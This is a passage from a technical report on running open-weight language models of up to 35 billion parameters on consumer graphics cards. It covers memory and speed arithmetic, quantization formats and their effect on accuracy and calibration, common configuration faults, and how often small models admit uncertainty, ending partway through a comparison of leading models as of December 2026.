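# Running open-weight models under 35 billion parameters on consumer GPUs: what they can do and whether they admit uncertainty

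## Local models and what it means for one to admit uncertainty

A language model is a program that takes text and computes how probable each possible next token is, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, producing a full answer after hundreds or thousands of steps. The calculation uses parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the model's predictions fit the text it learns from. Small models have a few billion parameters, while the largest that anyone can download have more than a trillion.

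Training has two stages. Pretraining fits the model to a very large body of text and produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence, in which developers train the model first on examples of instructions and good responses, then on human feedback about answers, and lately also on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. Whether the finished assistant ever outputs "I don't know" depends partly on which answers were rewarded in post-training.

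Many recent models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering. This often raises accuracy but takes longer. *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) timed a 4-billion-parameter model on medical exam questions. Even on a data-centre graphics card, the model took about 10 seconds per question when it answered directly and 81 seconds when it reasoned first.

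### Open weights, total parameters and active parameters

Most people use language models through a provider, which keeps the parameters on its own servers and processes the user's text there. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, or weights, and run the model on their own machine. A fully open model also comes with its training data and process. The British civic-technology charity mySociety notes in *Running open LLM models* (2025) that these let someone recreate the model step by step and see what went into it. Most of the models relevant here come without them, but running a model requires only the weights.

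Which models a home computer can run depends mainly on the memory of its graphics card (VRAM). Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits, so a single consumer card can hold a model of up to roughly 35 billion parameters.

A dense model uses every parameter for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. Google's *Gemma 4* announcement includes a dense model with 31 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion, of which 3.8 billion are active for any one token. The active count largely determines a model's speed, while the total count determines how much memory it needs and is the better guide to how many facts it holds. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) found that among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in factual recall and active parameters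 explained 41%. A mixture-of-experts model may therefore know a good deal more than a dense model that runs at the same speed.

### Who runs models locally, and why

The best-documented group is r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum about running open models at home. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments from the forum, written between March 2023 and January 2025. Members wanted to keep private data and code off other companies' servers. They also wanted a model that stays the same, because providers' unannounced updates had broken their work. Some wanted to experiment without ongoing charges, and some wanted models without providers' content filters. These members are enthusiasts, and their reasons may not be everyone's, but privacy, cost and independence also come up in the professional cases.

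Privacy is often a legal matter. Alkiek and colleagues point to European limits on moving health data outside the EU and to lawyers' duty of confidentiality to clients. A hospital or law firm can sign a contract with a provider to cover such data, but many organisations lack the legal review, IT team and money to pay for each query that this requires. Lausanne University Hospital, for example, bars staff from sending patient data to outside services and has modest computing capacity. Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026) therefore considered only models of 1 to 24 billion parameters when they tested language models on the hospital's French clinical records in *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital*.

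Running a model locally does not by itself keep the text private. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) examines popular programs for running models, such as LM Studio and Ollama, and concludes that confidentiality depends on what the software stores, how long it keeps it, and how well it separates one client from another. Internet scans have also found local installations that anyone could reach.

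Running models locally saves people money if they already own the GPU or keep it busy. One forum member in the study by Lee and colleagues calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home took \$20 of electricity, against \$400 through the cheapest provider, but this leaves out the price of the hardware. Another calculated that an Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years to pay for itself compared with using OpenAI's models.

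Running a model locally makes a user independent of its provider, a benefit that was fairly abstract until June 2026. That month Anthropic released Fable 5. Within days it took Fable 5 and the more advanced Mythos 5 offline because the US government had ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using them (AP, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). Anthropic restored access on 1 July. No one can switch off a model that is already on a user's disk, and it also works without an internet connection.

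Caktus, a software consultancy, runs local models for a combination of these reasons. McNulty and Copeland (2026) explain in *How Caktus Runs and Uses Local Models* that some of the firm's clients rule out outside AI services. For everyday programming, the firm runs Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, on one RTX 5090, a consumer card with 32 gigabytes of memory. The model is at this report's size limit. McNulty and Copeland give four reasons for running it locally: client code stays on the firm's network, the firm can prototype private AI features for clients, it depends less on other companies' prices and policies, and the model is fast enough that they no longer think about the difference. For planning and long sessions, though, the firm uses a dense 27-billion-parameter model on a 96-gigabyte workstation card, which is not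 consumer hardware.

### Four replies to one question

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. Kalai is a computer scientist whose birthday appears in few places. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. DeepSeek-V3 has about 600 billion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so the problem is not limited to small models.

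A model can respond to such a question in four ways. It can give the right date. It can give a wrong date, such as "15 June", in the same tone, which is a hallucination (a plausible but false statement). It can decline to answer by outputting "I don't know", which is called abstention. Or it can hedge with an answer such as "Possibly 15 June, but I am not sure."

A hedged guess is hard to classify. Kirichenko and colleagues count responses that refrain from answering directly as abstentions, including those that express uncertainty or add caveats. A stricter definition would count a hedged wrong guess as a wrong answer. The hedge's value to the person asking depends largely on whether it carries information, and "I am not sure" carries none if the model adds it to everything.

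Calibration measures how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 70% confidence, about 70% are correct, which can only be checked over many answers. A model can be well calibrated without knowing anything useful. For example, a model that guessed people's birthdays at random and gave each guess a confidence of 1 in 365 would be almost perfectly calibrated. Similarly, a model that replies "I don't know" to every question never states a falsehood, but it is no use either. Users need a model that answers when it knows the fact and abstains when it does not.

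### Three cases that call for admitting uncertainty

Kalai's birthday is an example of a missing fact. The question has one correct answer, which some people know but the model lacks. Events after the end of training are also missing facts, though the model may have learned an answer that used to be true.

Some questions can't be answered, either because nobody knows the answer or because the question rests on a false premise, such as "In which year did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?" Questions of taste are similar, in that no single answer is correct for everyone.

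Other questions leave out information needed to answer them. In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

Each case needs a different response. If the model lacks a fact, it should search for it or admit that it doesn't know. If the question contains a false premise, the model should correct it. It should ask the dog owner how much the dog weighs, because a bare "I don't know" would be nearly as unhelpful as a made-up dose. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) draws a simpler distinction between questions that have a single correct answer the model cannot confidently produce and questions that no amount of knowledge would settle as they stand. This is a good test of whether a search would help, but it groups the dog owner with someone asking about something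 nobody knows, even though the dog owner can fix the question in one message.

*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) suggests viewing a model that answers when it should abstain as having answered a different question from the one the user asked. This fits the dog example well, since a model that names a dose must have assumed a weight, but it fits the birthday example less well because that question leaves no room for misreading.

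Models also decline requests because the answer could do harm, even when they are able to answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) surveys abstention from the perspectives of the query, the model and human values, and places these refusals under human values. The term "abstention" below refers only to declining because of uncertainty.

### Why the matter weighs more for small models

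Some factual errors have nothing to do with a model's size. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model cannot work it out and has to have stored it. Any model that generates statements can also be used to classify them as true or false, by accepting those to which it gives a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the rate at which a model generates errors is at least about twice the rate at which it misclassifies statements, and it must often misclassify statements about facts that follow no pattern. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This result applies to base models, and post-training could teach a model to abstain on these questions. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to, because most tests give no credit for "I don't know" and so reward guessing.

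Small models also have limited room for facts. Li draws on earlier experiments that estimated language models can store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. An institution's founding year takes about 9 bits, even if the model can already place it between 1500 and 2025. At 2 bits per parameter, a 30-billion-parameter model could store at most 60 billion bits, or 7.5 gigabytes, and the same parameters are also needed for grammar and reasoning. Li cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, the public database linked to Wikipedia, would take about 1,000 billion parameters, nearly thirty times the limit for a consumer card.

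Smaller models lack the more obscure facts. Training text mentions a few things constantly and most things hardly ever, and larger models remember more of the rarely mentioned ones. *KGHaluBench* (2026) reports that models of 8 to 32 billion parameters often fail to recognise the person or thing in the question at all, while larger models more often have the right subject and get a detail wrong.

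Li separates a model's skills, such as reasoning and following instructions, from the facts it can recall. Developers keep training more skill into the same number of parameters, but across 100 open-weight models of different ages, Li found no significant gain in factual recall at a given size. So a small model from 2026 can reason and write far better than its predecessor of the same size while recalling about as many facts. Its answers sound more reliable than they are, and readers who judge by fluency will trust some that are wrong.

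Size matters less for the other two cases. The dog's weight is missing from the question however large the model is.

A local user also has fewer ways to catch a mistake. Providers commonly connect their assistants to web search, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two open-weight models, notes that browsing tends to reduce hallucination. Local users have to set up search themselves, and those who chose a local model to work offline may not want it. The standard remedy for a hard question is to pass it to a larger model, but Alkiek and colleagues point out that sending it to the cloud gives up the privacy that was the reason for staying local. The remaining option is to hand the question to a person, and the small model has to signal when to do so. Sometimes no person is available. *Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) notes that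 small models often run inside devices that act without human oversight, where a wrong answer has direct consequences.

Anyone considering relying on such a model therefore needs to know which models fit on a given card and what they can do. They also need to know how to measure whether a model admits what it does not know, and how current small models perform on such tests. If a model guesses too much, the user needs to know whether it helps to instruct it to abstain, estimate its confidence from outside, train it further, or give it documents and a search tool. The last question is how safety is affected when anyone can run and alter these models without a provider in between.

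## Fitting a model onto a consumer graphics card

The size of a graphics card's memory limits which models fit and how much text they can handle, and the speed of that memory limits how fast they generate text. Quantization eases both limits but lowers quality by an amount that depends on how heavily the user compresses the model. The main examples here are two Nvidia cards, the RTX 3090 (released in 2020, with 24 gigabytes of memory) and the newer RTX 5090 (with 32 gigabytes).

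### What has to fit in memory

The weights take up most of the space, and their size follows from two numbers:

weights in bytes = total parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits each, so a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes. At 8 bits, it takes up 27 gigabytes. Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format, uses a little under 5 bits per weight because it also stores scaling factors. RigBase's *Best home rig for Qwen3.8 Flash-Next*, a page of speed measurements from home computers, uses 4.89 bits in its calculations. At 4.8 bits, the 27-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes.

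| Bits per weight | Size of weights | 16 GB card | 24 GB card | 32 GB card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 54 GB | Too large | Too large | Too large |
| 8 | 27 GB | Too large | Too large | Fits, about 5 GB left |
| 4.8 | 16.2 GB | No useful room left | Fits, about 8 GB left | Fits, about 16 GB left |

The remaining memory has to hold the context cache, the program's working data and often the computer's display. An 8-bit model is therefore a tight fit on a 32 GB card. *Qwen3.8-27B requirements* (Popular AI, 2026) lists a 48 GB card for the 8-bit version. For the 4-bit version, it describes 24 GB as workable and 32 GB as comfortable.

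Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in August 2026, has 27.78 billion parameters, according to alokrm's *Deploying Qwen3.8-27B* (2026). At 4.89 bits per parameter, the weights take up 17 GB, the same size that Tom's Hardware gives for the 4-bit weights in *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond*. That is too large for a 16 GB card, whose owner can use fewer bits per parameter or a smaller model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, took up about 13.6 GB on Hetzscholdt's home setup, described in *A six-year-old NVIDIA RTX 3090* (2026).

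For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula uses the total parameter count, because any expert may be needed for the next token. The total in a model's name may leave some parameters out. Qwen4-35B-A3B, which was released on 3 December 2026 and is at this report's size limit, has an additional 20-billion-parameter lookup table of word pairs and triples. InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here* gives the model's 4-bit download size as 35.2 gigabytes, compared with 22.1 gigabytes for its predecessor, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The table works well from ordinary system memory, and the rest of the model fits on an RTX 3090.

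### The context cache

When a model reads a token, each attention layer computes a "key" and a "value" for it, two lists of numbers that the model consults when it processes later tokens. The program keeps these lists so that it does not have to compute them again for every new token. Their total size is:

cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × bytes per value

The 2 stands for one key and one value. Heads are lookups that a layer performs in parallel, and the head size is how many numbers each key or value contains. Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model from Meta, has 32 layers with 8 key-value heads of size 128. At 2 bytes per number, each token adds 131,072 bytes. A text of 32,768 tokens needs 4.3 gigabytes, and the model's maximum of 131,072 tokens needs 17.2 gigabytes, more than its weights at 16 bits.

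Newer models need much less memory for the key-value cache. One method is a sliding window, in which most layers attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens and discard older keys and values. *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* reports that in Google's 31-billion-parameter model, 50 of the 60 layers use a window of 1,024 tokens and only 10 cover the whole text. At the full 262,144 tokens, this cuts the cache to about a sixth of what 60 full layers would need. The 10 full layers also have 4 key-value heads instead of 16, which brings the cache below a twentieth of that amount if all heads are the same size.

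Qwen3.8-27B combines standard attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers, which keep a running summary of fixed size however long the text grows. Only the standard layers add to the cache with each token. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4* describes a 4-bit build that fits the full 262,144-token context on an RTX 5090 if the program may use 97% of the card's memory. FriendliAI's *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4*, a copy of the same description, recommends reducing the context to about 205,000 tokens if the limit is 90%. The two settings differ by a little over 2 gigabytes and about 57,000 tokens, so each token takes up roughly 40 kilobytes or less. Llama-3.1-8B, with less than a third of the parameters, would need 65 kilobytes per token at the same precision.

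That build stores each cached value in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the size of the cache. Users can quantize the cache and the weights independently.

### How fast the model writes

To produce one token, the card has to read every active weight from its memory. The arithmetic takes far less time than the reading, so the ceiling on speed depends on memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the card can read per second:

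tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The RTX 3090 can read 936 gigabytes per second from its memory, and the RTX 5090 about 1,800. With a dense 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, the card has to read about 17 gigabytes for every token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B uses only 3 billion of its parameters for each token, and these take up about 1.9 of its 22 gigabytes.

| Card and model (about 4 bits) | Ceiling, tokens per second | Measured |
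|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090, dense 27B | 55 | 43–44 |
| RTX 3090, 35B-A3B | 490 | 156–184 |
| RTX 5090, dense 27B | 105 | 81 |
| RTX 5090, 35B-A3B | 950 | 171–250 |

Bartlett (2026) measured the RTX 3090 speeds in *Your GPU Is Mostly Waiting*. The dense model's speed on the RTX 5090 comes from the Hugging Face page. For the mixture-of-experts model on that card, *267 tok/s local inference on RTX 5090* (gen) reports 171 tokens per second, while McNulty and Copeland get 200 to 250 at Caktus with the card's power capped at 400 watts. The tests used different programs and formats, so small differences in speed mean little.

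The formula predicts the speed of dense models well, since they reach about four fifths of the ceiling on both cards. Mixture-of-experts models reach less than two fifths of it, probably because the formula leaves out the time spent choosing experts, reading the cache and starting many small calculations. They are still several times faster than a dense model on the same card. Replacing an RTX 3090 with an RTX 5090 nearly doubles the dense model's speed but speeds up the mixture-of-experts model much less.

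The card reads a prompt much faster than it writes, because it can apply each weight to hundreds of prompt tokens every time it loads it from memory. Bartlett's RTX 3090 read a 4,100-token prompt at 1,540 tokens per second, 35 times as fast as it wrote. At those rates, a 30,000-token document takes about 20 seconds to read, while 5,000 tokens of reasoning take nearly two minutes to write.

Some models can also produce several tokens each time they read the weights. In speculative decoding, a small helper predicts the next few tokens and the main model checks them in one pass, keeping those that match its own output. If two predictions are right, the pass yields three tokens, and the text is the same as it would be without the helper. A helper built into Qwen3.6-27B raised Bartlett's speed from 38 tokens per second to between 61 and 64. The benefit for mixture-of-experts models is less certain.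 The user gen's speed rose from 171 to 267 tokens per second, but gen also switched programs between the two runs. In InsiderLLM's test of Qwen4-35B-A3B, the built-in helper slowed the model down by 2% to 18%. Each predicted token may need different experts, so checking several together can mean reading more weights.

Tom's Hardware ran Qwen3.8-27B on desktop graphics cards and on machines whose processor and graphics chip share memory. It found that ample memory could not make up for poor software. It also warned against relying on the speeds people usually quote, which are measured with an empty context. A longer context slows a model down, though sometimes only slightly. On an RTX 3090, Qwen4-35B-A3B fell from 127 tokens per second to 121 once the context held 8,192 tokens.

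### When the model is larger than the card

A program can leave part of a model in the computer's ordinary memory, which is much slower than the graphics card's. The desktop that Tom's Hardware uses for its tests has DDR5-5200 memory, which can deliver about 83 gigabytes per second with the usual two channels. A dense 17-gigabyte model stored entirely in that memory could generate no more than 5 tokens per second.

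Mixture-of-experts models lose less speed when part of the model has to sit in system memory. The parts that every token uses, such as attention, stay on the card, and the experts move to system memory, where the processor needs only a few of them per token. With all its experts in system memory, Qwen4-35B-A3B generated 42 tokens per second on InsiderLLM's RTX 3090 machine and used 3.5 GB of the card's memory. Prompt reading slowed more, from 4,614 tokens per second to 610. A 12 GB RTX 3060 generated 34 tokens per second with the experts of 24 layers in system memory. Techyon's *Inference Performance Deep Dive* reports 56 tokens per second for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on a 16 GB RTX 5080 with a context of 128,000 tokens.

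So 12 gigabytes are enough to run a 35-billion-parameter model at a speed most people would accept for chat. But putting the wrong part of the model on the card can make it very slow. When InsiderLLM forced the Qwen4 lookup table into the RTX 3090's memory, using a much more compressed build to make room, the speed fell to 2.25 tokens per second.

### How quantization works

Four bits can represent 16 different values, so 4-bit quantization rounds each weight to one of 16 levels. The program chooses the levels separately for each small block of weights. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, describe the basic procedure. Suppose a block contains the weights −0.30, −0.14, 0.07 and 0.45 (real blocks are larger, often 32 weights):

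1. Find the range. The smallest weight is −0.30 and the largest 0.45, so the range is 0.75.
2. Divide the range by 15, the number of steps between 16 levels. The result, 0.05, is the block's scale.
3. Subtract the smallest weight from each weight, divide by the scale and round. This gives the codes 0, 3, 7 and 15, which take 4 bits each. The file also stores the scale and the smallest weight once for the block.
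4. To use the weights, multiply each code by the scale and add the smallest weight back. The block becomes −0.30, −0.15, 0.05 and 0.45.

The two middle weights are now off by 0.01 and 0.02. Three bits allow only eight levels, so the scale grows to 0.107 and the same two weights become −0.19 and 0.02, both off by about 0.05. As a rule, each extra bit cuts the average squared error to about a quarter of its previous value.

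Small blocks limit the damage from unusually large weights. If the last weight in the example were 3.45 instead of 0.45, the scale would rise to 0.25, and −0.14 and 0.07 would both become −0.05. But every block needs its own scale and minimum. If these take 16 bits each, 4-bit quantization uses 4.25 bits per weight with blocks of 128 weights and 5 bits with blocks of 32.

Most home users encounter the formats of llama.cpp, a free program for running models, which handle this trade-off in different ways. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) explains them in detail. The older, simpler Q4_0 and Q8_0 formats store one scale per block of 32 weights and no minimum. Q4_1 adds the minimum. The newer "K" formats, such as Q4_K_M, group weights into blocks of 256 with smaller blocks inside, and save space by quantizing the scales as well. The final S, M or L stands for small, medium or large.

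Other software uses other formats. GPTQ and AWQ use sample text to estimate which rounding errors matter most. Researchers often use the bitsandbytes library because it can quantize a model as it loads. Its 8-bit method is LLM.int8() and its 4-bit format is NF4. NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format with blocks of 16 weights, needs a Blackwell-generation card such as the RTX 5090. At the extreme, each weight in the ternary model Bonsai 2 27B is −1, 0 or +1. The model takes up less than 7 gibibytes, and Bartlett measured it at 78 tokens per second on an RTX 3090, nearly twice the speed of Qwen3.8-27B at 4 bits.

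### What quantization costs in accuracy

Kurt converted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into 13 llama.cpp formats and ran the same five tests on each. The tests cover school mathematics (GSM8K), common sense, following instructions, general knowledge (MMLU) and truthfulness. The bits per weight in this selection are calculated from the sizes of Kurt's files and are higher than the format names suggest.

| Format | Actual bits per weight | Average of five tests | GSM8K | MMLU |
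|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 69.5 | 77.6 | 63.5 |
| Q8_0 | 8.5 | 69.4 | 77.5 | 63.4 |
| Q5_0 | 5.6 | 69.9 | 79.1 | 63.2 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.9 | 69.2 | 77.4 | 62.4 |
| Q4_K_S | 4.7 | 69.2 | 77.3 | 62.1 |
| Q3_K_L | 4.3 | 68.8 | 74.1 | 62.3 |
| Q3_K_M | 4.0 | 68.1 | 73.2 | 62.0 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.6 | 65.5 | 68.3 | 59.3 |

At 8 bits the model's scores are practically unchanged, and at 4 bits they drop by about a third of a point on average. The 5-bit format Q5_0 scores higher than the original model, though Kurt cautions that this may be noise. The smallest 3-bit format loses 9 points in mathematics, where one wrong step spoils the answer, and 4 in general knowledge. Common-sense scores barely change in any format.

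A small average loss from quantization can hide a large loss on a single task. In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) quantized models of roughly 3 to 7 billion parameters with bitsandbytes and usually found losses of 1% to 4%. But 4-bit Llama-2-7B lost 14% on detecting toxic comments, and 8-bit Phi-2 lost 17% on judging film reviews. Tests with short answers may also miss faults that appear in longer work, and the developer Alex Ellis has reported loops and errors in compressed models.

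Very small models lose more accuracy when quantized. Khan and T tested Qwen3-0.6B on 8,398 multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy was 49.6% at 16 bits, 49.5% at 8, 36.8% at 4 and 24.6% at 3, which is no better than guessing. They used the plain rounding shown above, without the refinements of the K formats, so a good 4-bit file would probably do better. Still, this model lost 13 points at 4 bits, while one with 8 billion parameters lost a fraction of a point, which suggests that results from larger models do not carry over to tiny ones.

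A fixed amount of memory can hold a small model at high precision or a larger one at low precision. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues, 2026) compared models from under 1 billion to 70 billion parameters at 2 to 16 bits. At 4 bits, Qwen3-32B takes about as much memory as Qwen3-8B at 16 bits, around 15 gigabytes. For a given amount of memory, the larger model at 4 bits generally gave the best accuracy. At 3 and 2 bits this advantage usually disappeared, because rounding changed the model's predictions too much for the extra parameters to compensate. These results support the common advice to use the largest model that fits at 4 bits, and to go lower only if nothing else fits.

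### What it costs in calibration, hallucination and abstention

Quantization can change a model's answers without reducing its accuracy. In Khan and T's tests, the 6.25-bit version of Qwen3-0.6B scored 49.8%, slightly above the 8-bit version, but 15.8% of its answers were different. Nearly equal numbers of answers changed from correct to wrong and from wrong to correct. A model's confidence could similarly shift without any change in its accuracy score.

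Measured changes in calibration at 8 and 4 bits are mostly small and go in both directions. Singh and Sajjad found that 4-bit models were usually slightly less confident, but calibration improved in some and worsened in others. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Of 80 changes in calibration error, 11 were distinguishable from zero, compared with about 4 expected by chance, and they showed no consistent direction.

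A user who wants a model to abstain needs its confidence to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct the same 3,000 trivia questions at 16 bits and in the 5-bit format Q5_K_M. Across four subject areas, AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.68 at 16 bits and from 0.62 to 0.71 at 5 bits, and the subjects ranked in the same order. So quantization did little harm to the confidence signal, which was already weak at 16 bits. Ayadi and colleagues found the signal strongest in medium-sized models at 4 bits. At 4 bits and above, it weakened in the largest models even though their accuracy kept rising.

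Evidence on hallucination is more mixed. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) measured how often small Qwen models invented software package names when writing commands. For the model with half a billion parameters, the rate rose from 40.6% to 43.0% at 8 bits, and far more steeply at 4 bits. Abbas and colleagues had their models choose between a correct and a hallucinated answer. At 4 bits, three of the eight models became significantly better at this and three became significantly worse.

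The scoring method alone could reverse the result. For one model, SmolLM2-1.7B, accuracy at 4 bits rose by 9.8 points when scoring used the text of each answer, but fell by 13.6 points when the model picked a lettered option. With the 8-bit method in bitsandbytes, answers also depended on which other questions the program processed at the same time. Regrouping the questions changed 57% to 119% as many answers as quantization did. A single figure for how quantization affects hallucination is therefore weak evidence unless it holds under another scoring method.

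None of these studies measured how often a model volunteers "I don't know" before and after quantization. The nearest evidence comes from BBQ, a social bias test that Abbas and colleagues included. Its ambiguous questions ask, for example, which of two people did something when the text doesn't contain the answer, and the correct choice is "cannot tell". At 4 bits, seven of the eight models changed by less than 1 percentage point on these questions, and the other improved by 2.6 points. That is mildly reassuring, but choosing "cannot tell" from a list is easier than admitting ignorance unprompted. Refusing harmful requests is a separate behavior, and it did weaken at 4 bits, with the share of such requests that models complied with rising by an estimated 2.6 points.

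The thin evidence matters because published scores usually come from hosted versions that run at higher precision than a home user's copy. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) notes that earlier research largely overlooked hallucination in quantized models. People who make quantized files often check them only briefly. The Hugging Face page for the 4-bit Qwen3.8-27B build reports that the build scored 75% on a 20-question test, the same as another 4-bit build. A test that small would reveal a broken file but not a change of a few points in how often the model guesses. At 4 bits and above, a published abstention score is a reasonable first estimate for models of several billion parameters, but anyone who depends on it should repeat the test on the file they run.

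### Which program to use

Four programs cover most local use. llama.cpp runs on CPUs as well as graphics cards, can split a model between them, and offers detailed control through command-line options. Its developers quickly add support for new formats and model designs. Ollama runs on top of llama.cpp and reduces the setup to a single command that downloads and starts a model. Hetzscholdt combined Ollama with Open WebUI, a chat page for the browser, and needed no programming expertise. LM Studio suits people who prefer to find, download and chat with models in one desktop window.

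vLLM is a server program for several users or several automated agents working at once. One user in *MTP+llama.cpp*, a discussion on Nvidia's developer forum, stays with llama.cpp for coding but finds that it handles simultaneous requests less well than vLLM. vLLM takes more effort to set up, and the same user had not managed to get it running.

Caktus uses vLLM for both models. Its RTX 5090 runs Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in NVFP4 at about 4.5 bits per weight, with some sensitive layers left at 16 bits and the context cache at 8. This leaves room for a context of 262,000 tokens, but only for one request at a time. The dense Qwen3.8-27B on the 96-gigabyte card runs at 8 bits and can serve up to 16 requests at once. The machine is accessible only through a private network.

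Users should also record which version of llama.cpp they run. BestHub's *Can Gemma 4 on a MacBook Pro or NVIDIA Blackwell Replace Cloud* found that the choice of version could make Gemma 4 up to 3.3 times slower, and it recommends staying with one that works.

### Faults that look like a bad model

A local model can give poor answers because of its settings, and several of these faults are easy to mistake for ignorance or hallucination.

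The context length is the first thing to check. To save memory, a program may reserve space for far fewer tokens than the model can handle. Once the text outgrows that space, some programs drop part of it without an error. A user who pastes in a long contract may then get a confident answer about a clause that never reached the model. Automated agents reach the limit sooner because their own instructions are long. BestHub had to set the context to 32,768 tokens for Gemma 4 to work with the coding tool Codex. To test for dropped text, a user can put an invented fact at the start of a long document and ask about it at the end.

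A wrong chat template causes subtler problems. Post-training uses special markers to show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. The template inserts these markers, along with descriptions of any tools the model may use. If it puts them in the wrong place, the model may ignore instructions, continue the user's message or produce tool requests that fail. Official templates can contain such errors too. McNulty and Copeland use corrected templates published by a member of the Qwen user community, and Sleeping Robots' *Qwen 3.8 27B on Strix Halo* recommends them for tool use and reasoning mode. Google corrected its Gemma 4 template in July 2026.

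Sampling settings control how the program picks each token from the probabilities the model computes. A high temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance, which can produce a wrong answer to a question the model would otherwise get right. A very low temperature can make some reasoning models repeat themselves without stopping. Developers usually publish recommended values with the model, but a program's defaults may differ.

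Limiting the output length can also cause problems. In its notes on another quantized Qwen model, FriendliAI recommends allowing at least 4,096 tokens, because the reasoning can use up a smaller allowance before the answer begins. The user then sees an empty or unfinished reply, which a careless tester might count as an abstention.

Sometimes a model gives a correct answer that the software around it cannot use. In InsiderLLM's *Qwen's Coding Model Looked Like the Worst*, Qwen3-Coder-30B scored 61% on a programming test, against 84% for the general-purpose Qwen3.6-27B. About two thirds of its failures were correct programs followed by an explanation, which the test tried to run as code. Adding a stop sequence, a piece of text that ends the model's output when it appears, fixed the problem. On a second programming test, the two models tied.

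If a model still seems worse than its reputation, the user can send the same question, without any private details, to a hosted copy of it. A good answer from the hosted copy suggests the problem is in the local settings or the quantized file. If both copies give the same kind of made-up answer, changing the settings is unlikely to help.

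## What local models can and cannot do

As of December 2026, the best models that run on one consumer card do well on hard exam questions and clearly described programming tasks. Even with the right settings, they fail most long tasks and most questions that only specialists can answer, and on broad measures they trail the best hosted models by roughly a year. Most of the scores below come from hosted copies, so a 4-bit copy run at home may do slightly worse.

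### The leading models in December 2026

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index. The last column of the table gives scores on the current version, version 5. Claude Opus 5.5 led that index with 58 points in early November (Blake, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 Tops AI Index With Score of 58*).

| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Released | Index |
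|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen4-35B-A3B (edge case) | Alibaba | 35 billion, plus add-ons | 3 billion | December 2026 | 25 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | Thinking Machines | 26 billion | 5.4 billion | November 2026 | 20 |
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | Nanbeige | 33 billion | All | November 2026 | 20 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | 27 billion | All | August 2026 | 20 |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta | 30 billion | All | 2026 | 6 |
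| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 31 billion | All | April 2026 | – |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 21 billion | 3.6 billion | August 2025 | – |

Qwen4-35B-A3B is the newest of these models and has the highest score. According to *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 智东西, it also beats Ling-3.2-air, a 124-billion-parameter model that scores 23. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports that it accepts text, images and video, and that users can choose among four levels of reasoning effort or turn reasoning off. Qwen's download page lists 57 billion parameters instead of 35 billion because it also counts the 20-billion-parameter lookup table and a 2-billion-parameter helper for speculative decoding.

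Inkling 2 Mini passes each token three times through 12 of its 24 layers, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026). It uses 3.1 billion different parameters per token, or 5.4 billion counting reused parameters on each pass. The higher figure is probably the better guide to its speed, since the card has to compute every pass. At 4.89 bits per weight, the model takes up about 16 GB, which suits a 24 GB card.

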